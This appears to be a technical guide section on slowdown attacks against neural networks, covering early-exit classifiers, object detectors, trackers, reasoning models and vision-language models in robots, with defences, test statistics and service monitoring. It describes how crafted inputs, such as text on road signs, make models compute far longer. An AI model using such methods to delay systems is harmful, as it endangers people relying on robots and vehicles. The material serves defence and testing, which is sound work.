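An attacker may be able to make a system late without changing its answer. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys such slowdown attacks. Most of them give one stage of the computation far more to process than usual. In an early-exit network, the attacker's input keeps confidence low, so the network runs more layers. In an object detector, the input creates thousands of false candidate boxes. In a reasoning model, added material can make the model reason for much longer.

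The first three rows below come from studies in that survey. The last comes from *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026), in which Han, Wu and Chen placed text in road images for models that process both images and language.

| Target | Normal time | Time under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Early-exit image classifier, split between a device and the cloud | 0.5 ms | About 11 ms |
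| Object detector | 15.2 ms | 41.4 ms |
| Object tracker | 3.3 ms | 139.9 ms |
| Vision-language model, one road image | 8.2 s, with harmless text | 47.7 s |

The strongest text that Han and colleagues tested slowed one model by a factor of 6.96 across 3,000 road images. A printed sign in front of a robot's camera slowed three models by factors of 2.0 to 4.7. Random text had almost no effect, so tests with random signs would have missed the weakness.

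Tests with inputs designed to cause wrong answers can miss the longest running times. *A Panda?* (2020) tried several standard attacks of this type on early-exit networks, and many made the networks finish sooner. In one case, accuracy fell from 87% to 3% while a measure of computation saved rose from 0.83 to 0.93. Engineers therefore need a separate search for inputs that maximise running time.

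A large slowdown in one stage may still be harmless to the whole system. If the stages run one after another, Gu and colleagues give the overall slowdown as

1 + f × (A − 1)

where f is the stage's normal share of the total time and A is how many times slower the stage becomes. Suppose a car's software normally takes 500 milliseconds and has 700 available. If the tracker accounts for 5% of the time, an attack has to slow it more than ninefold before the plan is late. An attack called SlowTrack slowed the tracker in one set of tests by an average factor of 454 and the whole camera system by 28. In simulation, it caused crashes in about 95% of runs, compared with 30% for earlier attacks.

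Some published figures make the danger look greater than it is. One attack on reasoning models reportedly produced output 287 times as long as the attacker's prompt, but only six to seven times as long as the model's output for ordinary questions. Gu and colleagues also describe an independent retest of four attacks on detectors, in which the attacks didn't transfer between detector versions or sizes. According to the retest, such attacks couldn't make a detector exceed a limit of 100 to 500 milliseconds if the GPU removed the duplicate boxes, although this conclusion was based partly on calculation and not on direct measurement of each attack.

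The most reliable defence is a hard limit on how much work enters each time-consuming stage. Limiting a stage's results may be too late, because the stage has already done the work. One defence against SlowTrack limits how many objects the tracker compares and removes likely false ones. It reduced tracking time from 139.9 to 6.3 milliseconds and the share of frames that missed a 50-millisecond deadline from 100% to 0.7%. It didn't restore the tracker's accuracy, so the car would still get poor results, though on time.

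In *Can't Slow me Down*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead trained detectors to ignore false objects. This raised the speed on a small device under attack from 13 to 43 frames per second, but it also lowered one detector's normal accuracy score on driving images from 50.7 to 34.6. The strongest attacks also pushed a data-centre GPU below 30 frames per second, so better hardware alone does not solve the problem.

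For reasoning models, a limit on tokens or time works even if nobody recognises the attack. Detection is less dependable, and in one study in the survey the attack evaded each of three detection methods more than 98% of the time. Han and colleagues recommend hard limits with a fallback but did not test them. Even if the limits work, an attacker who can trigger the fallback repeatedly can keep a robot stationary all day, so engineers should measure how often the fallback runs under attack. Gu and colleagues found no defence shown to limit an attack's effects across a complete system.

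### What a test without failures can show

If the true failure rate is p, the probability of passing n independent trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. This is the highest failure rate at which the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is still at least 5%. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is 1%. To support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a team needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 in total if one fails.

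Many published tests are far smaller. The driving study that found the drop at 150 milliseconds used 12 runs per configuration. Even 12 runs without a collision would be compatible with a true collision rate of up to 22%. *vla.cpp* (2026) warns that its samples of ten robot runs reveal little when success is close to 100%. In another of its tests, the robot succeeded in 12 to 15 runs out of 20, depending on the computer and software that ran the model. The 95% intervals are roughly 39% to 78% for 12 successes and 53% to 89% for 15, so these results can't establish which setup is best.

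The 3/n rule also requires the trials to be independent. The 19 runs in a sweep are not independent, because they all use the same scene. Failures under load are not independent either, because the same busy server or crowded aisle slows many answers in a row.

Suppose a team tests 30,000 plans, 100 from each of 300 trips. If an overloaded computer makes nearly every plan on a trip late, the team has learned about only 300 separate situations. Its bound is then 1% instead of 1 in 10,000. For less extreme clustering, a standard approximation is

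effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of trials in each group and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 100 plans per trip and a correlation of 0.1, the 30,000 plans count as about 2,750, and the bound is roughly 1 in 900. A test without failures can't reveal the correlation, but the recorded running times may show whether slow plans come in clusters.

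The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the test. A team that has run thirty thousand trials on quiet nights still needs a separate sample for the afternoon rush. Engineers can find weaknesses by introducing faults when the safety margin is smallest, but those tests don't measure the failure rate in normal use. Showing that a failure rate is as low as one in a billion would take an impractical number of trials, so the team has to rely mainly on a verified fallback and a proof that it will start in time.

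### Monitoring in service

After release, the system should record how often an answer is late (the miss rate) and how often the fallback runs (the fallback rate). These can differ because the fallback also replaces invalid answers, and because the system may use a late answer anyway. The requirement's labels "finished", "partial" and "fallback" make the cases easy to count. A component that keeps working when the model crashes should do the recording, because otherwise the log may omit the worst failures.

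Both rates need a breakdown by condition and a count of consecutive events, because an hourly average can't show whether the system exceeded the requirement's limit on repeated misses.

Near misses, such as answers that arrive just before the cut-off and stops that leave very little space, can give an earlier warning. Suppose 1 answer in 1,000 normally arrives in the last 50 milliseconds, but after an update 1 in 100 does. The robot may not have missed a deadline yet, but it has lost much of its margin. The team should investigate before the next busy period.

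A new model, processor or driver can change the timing, as can a different number of users on a shared server. Earlier trials then no longer support the same failure rate. After a model change, engineers should repeat the sweep, the load test and the search for slow inputs. After a hardware change, they should also time the switch to the fallback again. If an outside company hosts the model, it may change the model or server without notice, so engineers should run a short sweep every day and keep the previous version ready if the provider allows it.
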